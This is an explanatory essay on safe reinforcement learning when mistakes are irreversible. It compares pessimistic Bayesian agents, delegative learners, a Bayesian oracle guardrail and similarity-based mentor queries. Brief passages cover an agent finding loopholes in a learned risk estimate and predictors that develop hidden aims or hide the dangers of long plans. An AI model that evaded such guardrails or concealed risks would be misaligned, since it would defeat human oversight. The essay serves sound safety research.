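# Computational and dimensional barriers to safe learning with priors or with similarity

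## Learning where some mistakes cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or the learner, acts in an environment, observes what follows and receives a numerical reward at each step. The learner does not know in advance how the environment works and finds out by trying things. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that most algorithms with a mathematical guarantee rely, in effect, on trying every possible behaviour. A program learning a board game can do this because it can start a new game after every loss, but a program driving a car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

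A *catastrophe* is an error whose damage cannot be undone, whether it ruins a company or one delivery robot. A *trap* is a state or set of states that gives bad results and that the learner cannot leave. A learner that must avoid catastrophes cannot identify them by trial, so it needs some other reason to believe that an untried action is safe. Researchers have mainly used two approaches. Some give the learner a weighted list of hypotheses about the world and assume that the true one is on the list. Others assume that similar situations have similar safe actions. The first approach can require more computation than is available, and the second can require more experience or human help than is available.

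### The Heaven or Hell problem

Plaut and colleagues reduce the difficulty to a single choice between two untried actions. One leads to Heaven, a state with high reward, and the other to Hell, a state with low reward, and the learner can never leave either state. It cannot observe anything beforehand that distinguishes the two actions. If the reward per step is 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, then over T steps a learner that goes to Hell collects T − 1 less reward than one that goes to Heaven.

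Hutter gave an earlier version in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), using two environments that differ only in which first action is good. Whichever action the learner picks, it earns nothing in one of them, while an agent that knew the environment would earn T. Choosing at random does not solve the problem, because a learner that picks the first action with probability p expects to lose (1 − p)T in one environment and pT in the other, and the larger of those is at least T/2. More computing power does not help either, since the learner can know exactly how both environments work and still not know which one it is in. If the learner may also stand still, it gives up Heaven by doing so. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) concludes more generally that where traps may exist, no algorithm can guarantee good long-run performance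 without further assumptions, even over a finite set of possible environments.

The problem also affects current planning systems. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) studies planners that use a learned model of the average next state. The paper constructs two environments with identical averages, but a shortcut leads to an irreversible outcome, with probability p, in only one of them. A planner that uses only the averages must act the same way in both, so it loses time in at least one. If an episode lasts 200 time units, the shortcut takes 20 and p = 0.1, the losses in the two environments total at least 9 units.

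### How standard guarantees avoid the problem

Researchers usually measure a learner's performance by its *regret*, which is how much less reward it collects than some reference policy, often the best possible one. Many algorithms have proven regret bounds, and all of them have to address Heaven or Hell in some way.

One way to deal with mistakes that cannot be undone is to reset the learner. In the episodic setting of Azar and colleagues' *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the learner acts for a fixed number of steps and then starts over, so a fall down the stairs ruins at most the rest of one episode. This setting describes a simulator well.

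Another approach is to assume that the learner can recover from every error. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, call an MDP *communicating* if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. Its *diameter* D is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other, using the fastest policy for each pair. One regret bound they cite grows in proportion to D·S·√(A·T), up to logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions and T steps. If a robot's longest trip between two places in a building takes 200 steps by the fastest route, D is 200. If the building also has a stairwell that the robot can enter but not climb out of, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Bartlett and Tewari accept that no regret guarantee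 of this kind can cover MDPs in general.

Moldovan and Abbeel, in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), consider the ergodicity assumption impractical for most physical systems, which would break before they had explored much. According to *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), a weaker condition can be enough, namely that the agent can escape from every state and reach the best recurring set of states, but a fatal state violates that condition too.

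The least obvious way is to measure regret only from the learner's current state. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, He, Zhou and Gu (2020) add up V\*(s) − V(s) over the states s that the learner visits, where V\* is the value of the best policy from s and V is the value of the learner's own policy. The two are equal in Hell, so regret stops growing once the learner arrives there. He, Zhou and Gu acknowledge that an agent may get stuck in bad states early on, and that their guarantee is then not enough to ensure that it learns a good policy.

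*Asymptotic optimality*, the requirement that the learner's value approach the best value still attainable, has the same gap. Lattimore and Hutter note in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that an agent that walked into an inescapable "hell" would still count as optimal. Hutter had defended this way of counting as fairer in his 2000 paper, because a learner without the relevant information has made one wrong decision, not T of them. That seems right as a judgement of the learner's reasoning, but it is little help to someone deciding whether to let the robot into the building.

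The lenient standard can also encourage recklessness. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment. Such an agent must keep trying everything. If the agent cannot get near-maximal reward forever, the strongest version of the guarantee implies that, with probability 1, the agent either is destroyed or loses the ability to reach any state in which it could be destroyed.

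### Average regret and total risk

A standard guarantee is *sublinear* regret, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average regret per step goes to zero. This is a sensible goal when errors are recoverable, but it is too weak when a single error can be catastrophic. The total chance of catastrophe over the whole run must then be small, so the goal is *subconstant* regret, where total regret itself goes to zero as T grows.

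Suppose a robot makes T decisions and runs the same small risk of catastrophe at each, while a reference policy runs none. In all three rows below, the average risk per step goes to zero as T grows.

| Risk per step | Risk summed over T steps | Chance of no catastrophe, T = 10,000 | Chance of no catastrophe, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | √T | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |
| 1/T | 1 | 37% | 37% |
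| 1/T^1.5 | 1/√T | 99.0% | 99.9% |

In the first row, the average risk drops from 1% to 0.1% as the run gets longer. This satisfies a sublinear guarantee, but the robot still almost certainly falls down the stairs. Only the third row satisfies a subconstant guarantee.

The sum of risks for a given robot cannot shrink with time. The limit compares robots with different planned lifetimes, and the sum can be smaller for a longer lifetime because a designer who expects a longer run makes the robot more cautious from the first step. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) builds the requirement into its objective. The payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The learner tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe.

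Keeping the total risk of catastrophe small also limits the loss of ordinary reward. If the chance of catastrophe over a run of T steps is p, catastrophes reduce expected reward by at most about pT, which is sublinear in T if p goes to zero as T grows. But low regret does not guarantee a low risk of catastrophe. A robot that falls at step 9,900 of 10,000 loses at most 100 steps of reward, or 1% when averaged over the run, so a late catastrophe adds little to regret even when the measure counts all the reward lost in Hell.

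### Asking a mentor

One remedy is to let the learner ask a *mentor*, a human or a trusted policy, to show or take an action. Each request is a *query*. In Heaven or Hell, a single query to a competent mentor is enough to reveal the right action.

When the learner can ask a mentor for help, the reference policy is usually the mentor's own, which may be imperfect. A guarantee of doing nearly as well as the mentor is of little use if the mentor is careless, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no almost-always-safe mentor exists for a high-stakes application, it may be better to avoid the application. The number of queries should also be sublinear in T, so that the learner asks less and less often rather than leaving the mentor to do the job.

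A learner with a mentor still needs to know when to ask for help. A robot that asks at every step is safe but saves nobody any work. If it instead asks at random, on one step in a hundred, it will usually reach the top of the stairs without having asked.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove the sharper result that, in the worst case, any algorithm that makes a sublinear number of queries becomes nearly certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows, even when the mentor never would. Their construction places every situation on a line from 0 to 1 and cuts the line into many equal sections. Each section has its own safe action, and a query in one section gives no information about the others.

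With a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, at least 9,000 sections never receive a query, and the learner can only guess there. It guesses wrong about half the time, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Risk in this construction varies gradually along the line, so each wrong action is only slightly dangerous. With a slope of 1, a wrong action has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But the chance of taking all 450,000 without a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

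So even a mentor and gradual changes in risk together are not enough if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily irregular. The positive results in the same paper also assume a limit on how complicated that policy can be.

### Two reasons to trust an untried action

A robot delivers parcels in an office building it has never seen. It comes to a grey door that may lead to a corridor or a stairwell.

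A robot that reasons from a *prior* starts with a set of *world-models*, hypotheses that each give the probability of every observation and reward after any history and action. The prior is the weight the robot gives each world-model before seeing any data. Suppose it gives 90% to "grey doors lead to corridors" and 10% to "grey doors lead to stairwells". Its microphone then picks up an echo from behind a grey door, which has probability 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 under the second. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability its hypothesis gave the observation, which yields 0.09 and 0.08, then rescales the results to sum to one. This gives new weights of 53% and 47%, called the *posterior*. Without touching the door, the robot has gained a good reason to ask somebody about it.

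The rule only multiplies existing weights, so a hypothesis that starts with zero weight stays at zero. If grey doors open onto a loading dock, and no world-model on the list includes loading docks, the robot cannot learn this from any amount of evidence. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) therefore assumes that the true environment belongs to the set of world-models and has positive prior weight.

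Even a prior that contains the truth does not solve the Heaven or Hell problem. If the robot gives each world a weight of 50% and has no echo to tell them apart, it still does not know which one it is in. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), notes that for some sets of environments no single policy approaches the best average reward in every member. But the prior does let the robot measure its ignorance. If its plausible world-models disagree about the door, it can ask or keep away, as does the *pessimistic agent* of Cohen and Hutter, which picks the policy with the best worst-case value over its most probable world-models.

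A robot that reasons from similarity needs no such list. It describes its situation with coordinates, perhaps two for position and one each for heading, speed, load and floor slipperiness. The number of coordinates is the *state dimension* n, here 6. The basic assumption is *Lipschitz continuity*. A function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant L such that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·‖x − y‖ for all x and y, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. The *Lipschitz constant* L is the most that f can change per unit of distance.

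Let f be the chance of catastrophe from driving straight on, and suppose that L is 0.02 per metre, considering only position. If the robot knows that driving on was perfectly safe half a metre back, the chance here is at most 0.01. If the nearest such point is ten metres away, the bound is 0.2, and the robot should ask. Both papers by Plaut and co-workers use a related condition, *local generalization*, which limits how much worse the outcome can be when the robot copies the mentor's action from a nearby state.

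Relying on similarity can also mislead. At the edge of a staircase, moving five centimetres may raise the risk from 0 to 1. The constant L must then be at least 20 per metre, so the bound on the risk at a point half a metre away is at least 10, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

### Three costs

A method for safe learning can require a lot of *computation* (the calculation needed to choose each action), *experience* (the number of steps the learner must take before it does well), or *mentor queries*. A method that needs little of one may still be infeasible because of how much it needs of another. Theorists often report these requirements separately. For instance, He et al. prove that their algorithm's regret grows roughly with √(S·A·T), which concerns experience, and count its computing operations in a different formula.

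The main difficulty for learners that reason from a prior is computation. A problem is *intractable* when a method for solving it exists but would take longer than anyone could wait. Suppose 60 yes-or-no facts about the building matter to the robot, such as whether grey doors lead to stairs and whether the lift stops level with the floor. These facts can combine in 2^60 ways, which gives about 1.15 billion billion world-models. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 37 years to update the weights after one observation. Shortcuts exist when the hypotheses have a convenient structure, but Cohen and Hutter say they cannot ensure a tractable posterior in the general setting.

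Learners that rely on similarity do simpler calculations, mostly measuring distances, but they have difficulty covering the space of situations. Suppose the robot needs one query in every cell of a grid with ten divisions per coordinate. It would need 100 queries with two coordinates and a million with all six. The number of queries is *exponential in the dimension*, meaning that each added coordinate multiplies it, here by ten. At one query a minute, a mentor would take almost two years to answer a million queries, working day and night. A computer a thousand times faster would cut the 37-year update to about two weeks, but the robot would still need a million queries.

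## The case for reasoning over many world-models

Some researchers would rather use more computation than rely more on a mentor. One reason is that computers are getting faster, while mentors are not. Another is that past experience may not repeat. Cohen and Hutter point out that in a complex environment a learner hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice. Even if it does, an action the mentor once took there may no longer be safe, because the environment may have changed. For example, a corridor that was safe last week may have a hole in the floor today. Their learner therefore reasons about whole histories. Before acting, it works out what would follow under each of its more probable hypotheses.

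### How the pessimistic agent chooses

The pessimistic agent starts with a countable set of world-models, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, possibly without end. Each has a positive prior weight, and the weights sum to one. A world-model's predictions may depend on everything that has happened so far, so it can describe a building where the caretaker locks a door after every third delivery. The agent also has a countable set of mentor-models, each a policy the mentor might be following. Cohen and Hutter assume that the first set contains the true environment, μ, and the second contains the mentor's real policy.

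At each step the agent does four things:

1. It updates its posterior over the world-models by Bayes' rule. It treats the mentor-models the same way, but learns about them only from steps on which the mentor acted.
2. It forms the top set. It ranks the world-models by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β, which the designer fixes in advance.
3. It finds the policy with the best worst case. The value of a policy in a world-model is its expected future reward, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For each policy π, the agent takes the lowest value in the top set, min V_ν(π) over the world-models ν. It then picks the policy for which this minimum is largest. Cohen and Hutter call the result the pessimistic value.
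4. It decides whether to ask. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and computes what that mentor would earn in that world. If the answer beats the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, the agent lets the mentor act. It also does so whenever the pessimistic value is 0.

The rule about 0 serves as a warning. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some small positive number, so a value of exactly 0 can occur only in a hypothesis.

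Suppose the delivery robot has three world-models left when it reaches a grey door. It can go through or take a longer route that it knows well. The table represents this as a single choice.

| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of the door | Value of the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door leads to a corridor | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The door leads to a storeroom with a second exit | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
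| The door leads to a stairwell | 0.05 | 0 | 0.6 |

With β = 0.9, the corridor and the storeroom together have a weight of 0.95, so they form the top set, which excludes the stairwell. The worst case for the door is 0.7, which is better than the long route's 0.6, so the robot goes through the door, with a 5% chance of falling down the stairs. With β = 0.99, the top set includes all three models. The worst case for the door is then 0, so the robot takes the long route. A robot that maximised its average value would choose the door whatever β was, since the door averages 0.825.

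The robot may also ask the mentor. Suppose it gives equal weight to a mentor who opens grey doors and one who goes around them, and draws its random margin uniformly between 0 and 2. With β = 0.99, a door-opening mentor in the corridor world would earn 0.3 more than the pessimistic value, so the robot would ask 15% of the time. Averaged over all possible draws, it would ask about 6% of the time. If somebody closed the long route and standing still earned nothing, the pessimistic value would be 0 and the robot would certainly ask.

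### What Cohen and Hutter prove

The performance results hold for any β between 0 and 1. With probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually reaches or exceeds that of the mentor's, and the probability of a query goes to zero.

A Bayesian agent gives less and less weight to hypotheses that keep mispredicting what it sees, so eventually every hypothesis in the top set is right about the consequences of the agent's own behaviour. These hypotheses may still be wrong about things the agent never tries, so the argument also relies on the mentor. If the mentor's policy were worth noticeably more than the agent's, the agent would keep asking for help with a probability above some fixed level. It would then see the mentor's policy in action repeatedly and learn its value, and under the max-min rule it would not choose a policy worth less. The agent stops having a reason to ask once the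 mentor's policy is no longer worth more.

These results hold in the limit and give no rate of convergence. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but they knew of none for environments this general, except on the error in predicting the consequences of the agent's own policy. So we can't use the theorem to work out how many queries the robot will make in its first year.

The safety theorem covers the whole run. It applies to any event E that a program can recognise from the history and the latest action, within the computing limits that define the set of world-models. With probability at least 1 − (1−β)/(c_E·w(μ)), E either never happens or first happens on a step where the mentor chose the action. Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on E.

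The proof relies on an imaginary world, μ_E, that is identical to the true environment μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. If the set of world-models contains every program within certain limits on time and memory, it also contains μ_E, because a program can run μ and check for E at each step without exceeding those limits. So μ_E has positive prior weight, and c_E is the ratio of that weight to w(μ).

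Until E happens, μ and μ_E assign the same probability to everything the agent observes. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same factors, and their ratio stays at c_E. No evidence can rule out μ_E before E occurs, because its weight can become small only if the weight of the true model μ does too.

That rarely happens. When the agent's observations come from μ, the inverse of the truth's posterior weight does not rise on average, so a standard inequality limits the probability that it ever rises a lot. Similarly, a share price that does not rise on average has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever growing a hundredfold, because otherwise an investor could expect to profit by buying the share and selling it if it did. The truth's weight therefore has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its starting value.

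The top set leaves out less than 1 − β of the total weight, so it must include μ_E whenever μ_E has more weight than 1 − β. Any policy that would now cause E then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent prefers a policy with a positive worst case if there is one, and otherwise asks the mentor. The guarantee can therefore fail only if the weight of μ_E drops to 1 − β at some point. By the inequality, the chance of that is at most (1−β)/(c_E·w(μ)).

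The product c_E·w(μ) is the prior weight of μ_E. If that weight is 0.001, then β = 0.99999 limits the chance of failure to 1%. With β = 0.99, the upper bound is 10, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. In a rich set of world-models, w(μ) may be very small. Cohen and Hutter propose letting the mentor choose every action for a while before the agent takes over, so that the true world-model has already gained weight by then.

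### Why its holders think the price is worth paying

The designer does not have to describe the catastrophe. Each possible event has its own μ_E, and a β close enough to 1 protects against all events whose μ_E has enough prior weight, including ones that nobody has thought of. The theorem also covers disasters that people would not recognise until later. It needs no finite list of states, so the robot can consider hypotheses about a building that changes. It also needs no measure of distance, so nobody has to decide whether a grey door is more like a green door or a grey wall.

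Cohen and Hutter contrast this with methods that plan for the worst case within some margin of error around a known model. Those methods assume the learner already knows roughly how every state behaves. To learn this from experience, it would have to visit the failure states it is supposed to avoid.

The same generality makes the agent conservative, since the theorem applies to good novelties as well as bad ones. A robot that has never used the lift may need the mentor to call the lift the first time. In the extreme case, E is the event that the agent takes an action the mentor would never take. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes such an action goes to zero, provided that a program within the limits can recognise such actions.

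The pessimistic agent can do better than merely imitate its mentor, as a small example from Cohen and Hutter shows. A mentor flips a fair coin at every step, and heads earns 1 while tails earns ½. The agent takes only actions that the mentor also takes, but whatever β is, its long-run share of heads stays above one half with probability 1.

For complex environments they offer an informal argument instead. A 99% pessimistic agent should act on any pattern that it can establish with more than 99% confidence, and they tentatively suggest that people very often fail to notice and exploit patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. That may be right, but the safety theorem's guarantee does not necessarily hold for an agent with β = 0.99. In the example above, β had to be 0.99999, and an agent that cautious can exploit far fewer patterns.

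Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their result requires an intractable agent, which must keep a posterior over an enormous set of world-models and then find the best policy against several of them at once. They suggest that tractable approximations may preserve the results in practice, and possibly in theory. They also expect the agent to benefit once researchers find good heuristics for Bayesian reasoning.

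Whether an approximation keeps the guarantee depends on which models its heuristics keep. Until E happens, μ_E predicts exactly as well as μ. A method that improves predictions by keeping only the simplest model that fits will usually discard μ_E, since μ_E is the true model plus an extra clause. Such a method could predict the building's corridors almost perfectly and still lose the guarantee. An approximation has to preserve unlikely, pessimistic hypotheses that the data do not contradict, and tests of predictive accuracy cannot show whether it does.

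### Kosoy's delegative learner

If the set of hypotheses is finite, we can say how fast a learner learns. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* considers N hypotheses with equal prior weights. Each one combines a Markov decision process with a policy for the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. The states, actions and rewards are known and finite in number, and the learner is uncertain only about how the states change and how the mentor behaves.

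Kosoy requires the mentor to be *ε-sane*. A sane mentor never takes an action that lowers the best value attainable in the long run, so it never enters a trap. In every state, it also takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε. It may otherwise perform poorly. Where every action is safe, for example, a mentor that chooses at random can count as sane, and a learner that always delegated to it would do no better than random.

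The learner divides time into intervals. At the start of each one, it draws a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to the hypothesis's current weight, and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor has some chance of taking that action in the current state under every surviving hypothesis. If so, the learner takes the action, which is safe under all of them because a sane mentor never enters a trap. Otherwise, it delegates to the mentor. It then updates its weights with what it saw, including the mentor's choice if it delegated, and discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η.

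Suppose the robot is at the grey door. One surviving hypothesis predicts that the mentor goes through one time in five, and another predicts that the mentor never does, because a stairwell lies behind it. The robot delegates to the mentor. If the mentor goes through, the robot drops the stairwell hypothesis, which gave that action a probability of zero. If the mentor turns away, the stairwell hypothesis gains some weight.

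Delegation eventually ends because every request yields a minimum amount of information, proportional to η·ε, and the learner's initial uncertainty is only ln N. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most on the order of ln N/(η·ε).

The threshold η lets the learner discard very improbable hypotheses, which could otherwise force it to keep delegating. The risk is that the learner may discard the true hypothesis by mistake and then walk into a trap. Averaged over the hypotheses, the chance of discarding the true one is at most about η·N. With 100 hypotheses and η = 0.0001, that is at most about 1%. With ε = 0.1, the bound then allows some 460,000 delegations, up to a constant factor, and halving the risk doubles that number.

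The regret bound is easiest to understand in terms of an effective horizon, the number of steps before discounting makes later ones negligible. When the learner adjusts η and the interval length to this horizon, total regret grows at most as the horizon's ¾ power, and the number of delegations grows at most roughly as its ¼ power. If the horizon is 10,000 times longer, the bound on delegations is ten times larger and the bound on regret per step is ten times smaller. The total chance of entering a trap also shrinks, because η is smaller.

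So this learner has the rates that the pessimistic agent lacks, and it competes with the best possible policy, not just with the mentor's. But the regret bound for any single hypothesis contains a factor of N^1.5, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. If the unstated constant is 1, the bound guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds 10^12 steps. These figures are upper bounds, so actual performance may be much better. Kosoy's main contribution is to show that a finite rate exists despite traps.

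### An oracle that vetoes actions

Another version leaves the agent unchanged and checks its proposed actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a *guardrail*, a program that estimates the chance that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high. Unlike the pessimistic agent, this guardrail needs harm to be represented as an explicit yes-or-no variable, although its meaning may vary between hypotheses.

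The argument begins with a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world. If the members vote, the one who is right may be outvoted. If the committee instead adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, the true probability of harm cannot exceed that estimate. In practice some members are more credible than others, so the guardrail considers only theories with enough posterior weight.

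To select them, it goes through the theories from highest weight to lowest and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the selected theories, for any action. The proof of this bound uses the same inequality as the pessimistic agent's theorem.

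In the grey door example, the weights are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Setting α = 0.1 selects the corridor and the storeroom, so the estimated chance of a fall is 0. Setting α = 0.04 also selects the stairwell, and the estimate rises to 1.

The paper also gives a simpler bound for independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail can then use the single theory that maximises posterior weight times predicted harm. After enough data, that theory's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proposition does not specify how much data is enough, and a learner that changes its behaviour as it learns does not produce independent draws.

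Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested both bounds on an "exploding bandit". In each episode, an agent chooses up to 25 times among ten options. Ten yes-or-no features describe each option, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible lists. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the agent's pursuit of reward conflicts with its safety. Over 10,000 episodes, they compared the two bounds with a guardrail that uses the average estimate of harm across the posterior, and with one that is given the true list.

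When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. For the bound to hold with 95% probability in this experiment, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is well into the cautious range. The guardrail for independent data was similarly conservative.

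The cheating guardrail also lost many episodes when it allowed actions with a risk of up to 10%, even though it used the exact risk of each action. Risk accumulates over an episode, so twenty-five actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of death.

So the experiment supports the inequality but does not show that the bound works better in practice than a plain average. It also leaves open whether approximations work, because its 1,024 hypotheses are few enough for a computer to list easily. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem and say that approximating the set of selected theories is much harder than approximating only the posterior. They also ask how to keep an agent from finding loopholes in a learned risk estimate.

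### Learning to approximate the posterior

Exact Bayesian reasoning would have to sum over an exponential number of possible explanations for each question. One proposed solution is to train a neural network to do the reasoning through *amortised inference*. The network does most of the computation once, during training, and then answers each question quickly and approximately. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) develops this proposal into a design called Scientist AI, which predicts and explains but pursues no goals.

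The paper's best analogy is the game of Go. The rules fit on a page, but no computer can calculate perfect play. Neural networks still learned to play better than any human by practising on games generated from the rules. A good theory of the world might also be short, even though its consequences are hard to compute. A system with such a theory could generate its own training examples, including rare and dangerous situations.

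The paper also argues that the Bayesian objective is safer in itself. Ordinary training rewards a network for finding one explanation that fits, and does not penalise it for ignoring others that fit equally well. At the grey door, such a network might settle on the corridor explanation and predict no risk. A network trained to represent all plausible explanations would predict a 5% chance of a fall, and a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action.

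Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* states the central aim, that more computing power or better algorithms should bring greater assurance of safety. This aim is the position's most attractive feature because, if it is met, progress in AI lowers the barrier. However, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that researchers had tried these methods only on specialised theories, short enough for networks much smaller than the leading AI systems to generate.

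Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the fullest reply to the charge of intractability. They require a training objective whose only minimum is the exact posterior, so that more training brings the network closer to it. Until it gets there, they would lower the risk limit by the network's possible error. For example, if the network's estimate is within 0.4 percentage points of the posterior and the limit is 1%, the guardrail should require an estimate below 0.6%. If the possible error is large, the system should decline to answer.

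This is sound if someone knows the size of the error, but the paper assumes convergence and leaves measuring computational uncertainty to future work. The margin also holds with high probability over the questions the system is usually given, and a question about an untried, irreversible action may be unusual.

Their main safety theorem instead concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, such as consistently hiding the dangers of a long plan. Predictors with this pattern of errors should be very rare among those that predict equally well. Training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so it does not directly favor the dangerous ones. If the dangerous share is at most R at every level of accuracy, and training raises that share by a factor of at most C, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C·R.

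This addresses the fear that an approximate reasoner might develop hidden aims, but it does not restore the pessimistic agent's guarantee. The paper explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A robot that opens the wrong door makes this kind of mistake, and doing so once is enough to cause harm. For such cases, the argument relies on the margin and on the claim that the network approaches the posterior as computing power grows.

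### If the truth is not among the hypotheses

All these guarantees assume that the true world-model has positive prior weight. Critics can object that no list of hypotheses will contain an exact description of the real world, just as the robot's list did not include loading docks.

Proponents reply by making the set of world-models enormous. Cohen and Hutter suggest using all semicomputable stochastic world-models, which roughly means every world whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. This set is still countable, so every member can have a positive weight, and they consider it innocuous to assume that a set this large contains the true world. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue similarly from the Church–Turing thesis, the principle that a computer program can carry out any effective calculation. Every known scientific model can then be written as a program, and their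 set includes programs of any length, though longer ones start with exponentially less weight.

This reply is strong in principle, since an objector would have to claim that the world follows no computable law, even a probabilistic one. But it worsens the other quantities in the theorems. If each extra bit of description halves the prior weight, a true world-model that takes 20 more bits to describe starts with about a millionth of the weight. To keep the same guarantee, the pessimistic agent must then make 1 − β about a million times smaller. It must also reason over a much larger set of world-models.

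Bengio, Cohen and colleagues consider what happens if the true theory is missing from the set. With independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, meaning those that lose the least log-probability per observation on average. This is reassuring for ordinary prediction but less so for rare harms. Suppose harm follows one observation in 1,000, and a theory puts it at one in 10,000. The theory loses only about 0.0014 units of natural log-probability per observation through that error. A theory that underestimates the danger tenfold can therefore gain more posterior weight than one that gives harm a higher probability, if it predicts something harmless, such as the lighting in the corridors, slightly better.

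They list this among the problems still to solve, and hope for bounds that need only partial explanations of what might go wrong. People manage to be cautious using such explanations, without a complete theory of the world. With such bounds, a robot might need a hypothesis about what lies behind grey doors, but not about everything else in the building.

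## The case for relying on similarity between situations

A robot that relies on similarity only needs to know what its mentor did at a very similar grey door, without any theory of what lies behind this one. Plaut and colleagues develop this approach in two papers. The earlier one, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, addresses only safety. The 2026 paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extends the method to earning reward.

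They avoid Bayesian inference because it "suffers from tractability issues in complex environments". They accept that a finite list of possible environments would avoid these issues, but they think such a list is unrealistic for many real problems. Their objection is practical, and in an early version of the paper they add that it would be premature to give up on Bayesian ideas entirely.

The approach depends on a mentor, but many high-stakes systems already work alongside people. Plaut and colleagues mention a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and a backup driver in an autonomous vehicle. Occasionally asking for help is practical in such settings, provided the learner can tell when to ask.

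### Local generalization

Write p(s, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe on the current step if the robot takes action a in state s, and m(s) for the action the mentor would take there. *Local generalization* is the assumption that, for some constant L and all states s and s′,

|p(s, m(s)) − p(s, m(s′))| ≤ L·‖s − s′‖.

Each term on the left is the chance of staying safe in state s, one with the mentor's action for s and the other with the action the mentor would take in s′.

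Ordinary Lipschitz continuity instead compares the same action in two different states. If the mentor always picks the safest action, Lipschitz continuity with constant L implies local generalization with constant 2L. The mentor's action for s′ can be less safe in s than in s′ by at most L times the distance between the states. In s′, that action is at least as safe as the mentor's action for s, which can itself be less safe in s′ than in s by at most L times the distance. The two differences add up to at most 2L times the distance.

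The converse fails, which helps the robot. In the staircase example, the risk jumps within five centimetres, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 20 per metre. If the mentor always turns back two metres before the edge, however, any place where driving on would be fatal is at least 1.95 metres from any place where the mentor drives on. Turning back is safe everywhere, so local generalization holds with L of about 0.5 per metre. If the mentor instead drives to within ten centimetres of the edge, L rises to 20 per metre. A mentor who keeps a wide margin therefore makes the assumption much easier to satisfy.

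How the designer encodes a state as numbers also matters. The papers use the example of a spot on an X-ray. If it is safe to ignore a 3 mm spot, it is probably safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location. But if the risk of cancer rises abruptly above 3 mm, local generalization may fail when size is encoded as a single coordinate, because two very different cases are then close together. A better encoding would place them far apart, for example by adding a coordinate that is 0 for spots up to 3 mm and 1 for larger ones. The two spots would then be at least one unit apart, so L = 1 would allow for any jump in risk between them.

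One objection is that whoever adds this coordinate must already know that the danger starts at 3 mm, which is the kind of thing the learner was supposed to find out. Plaut and colleagues reply that the learner doesn't need the encoding itself, only the distance from its current state to the nearest of certain past queries, so it only has to recognise when a state is unfamiliar. They concede that this is far from trivial, but argue that it is easier than constructing a suitable encoding. They also point to research in psychology and education on how people transfer what they have learned to similar cases. That research is a good reason to think that useful measures of similarity exist, but not that any particular system has one.

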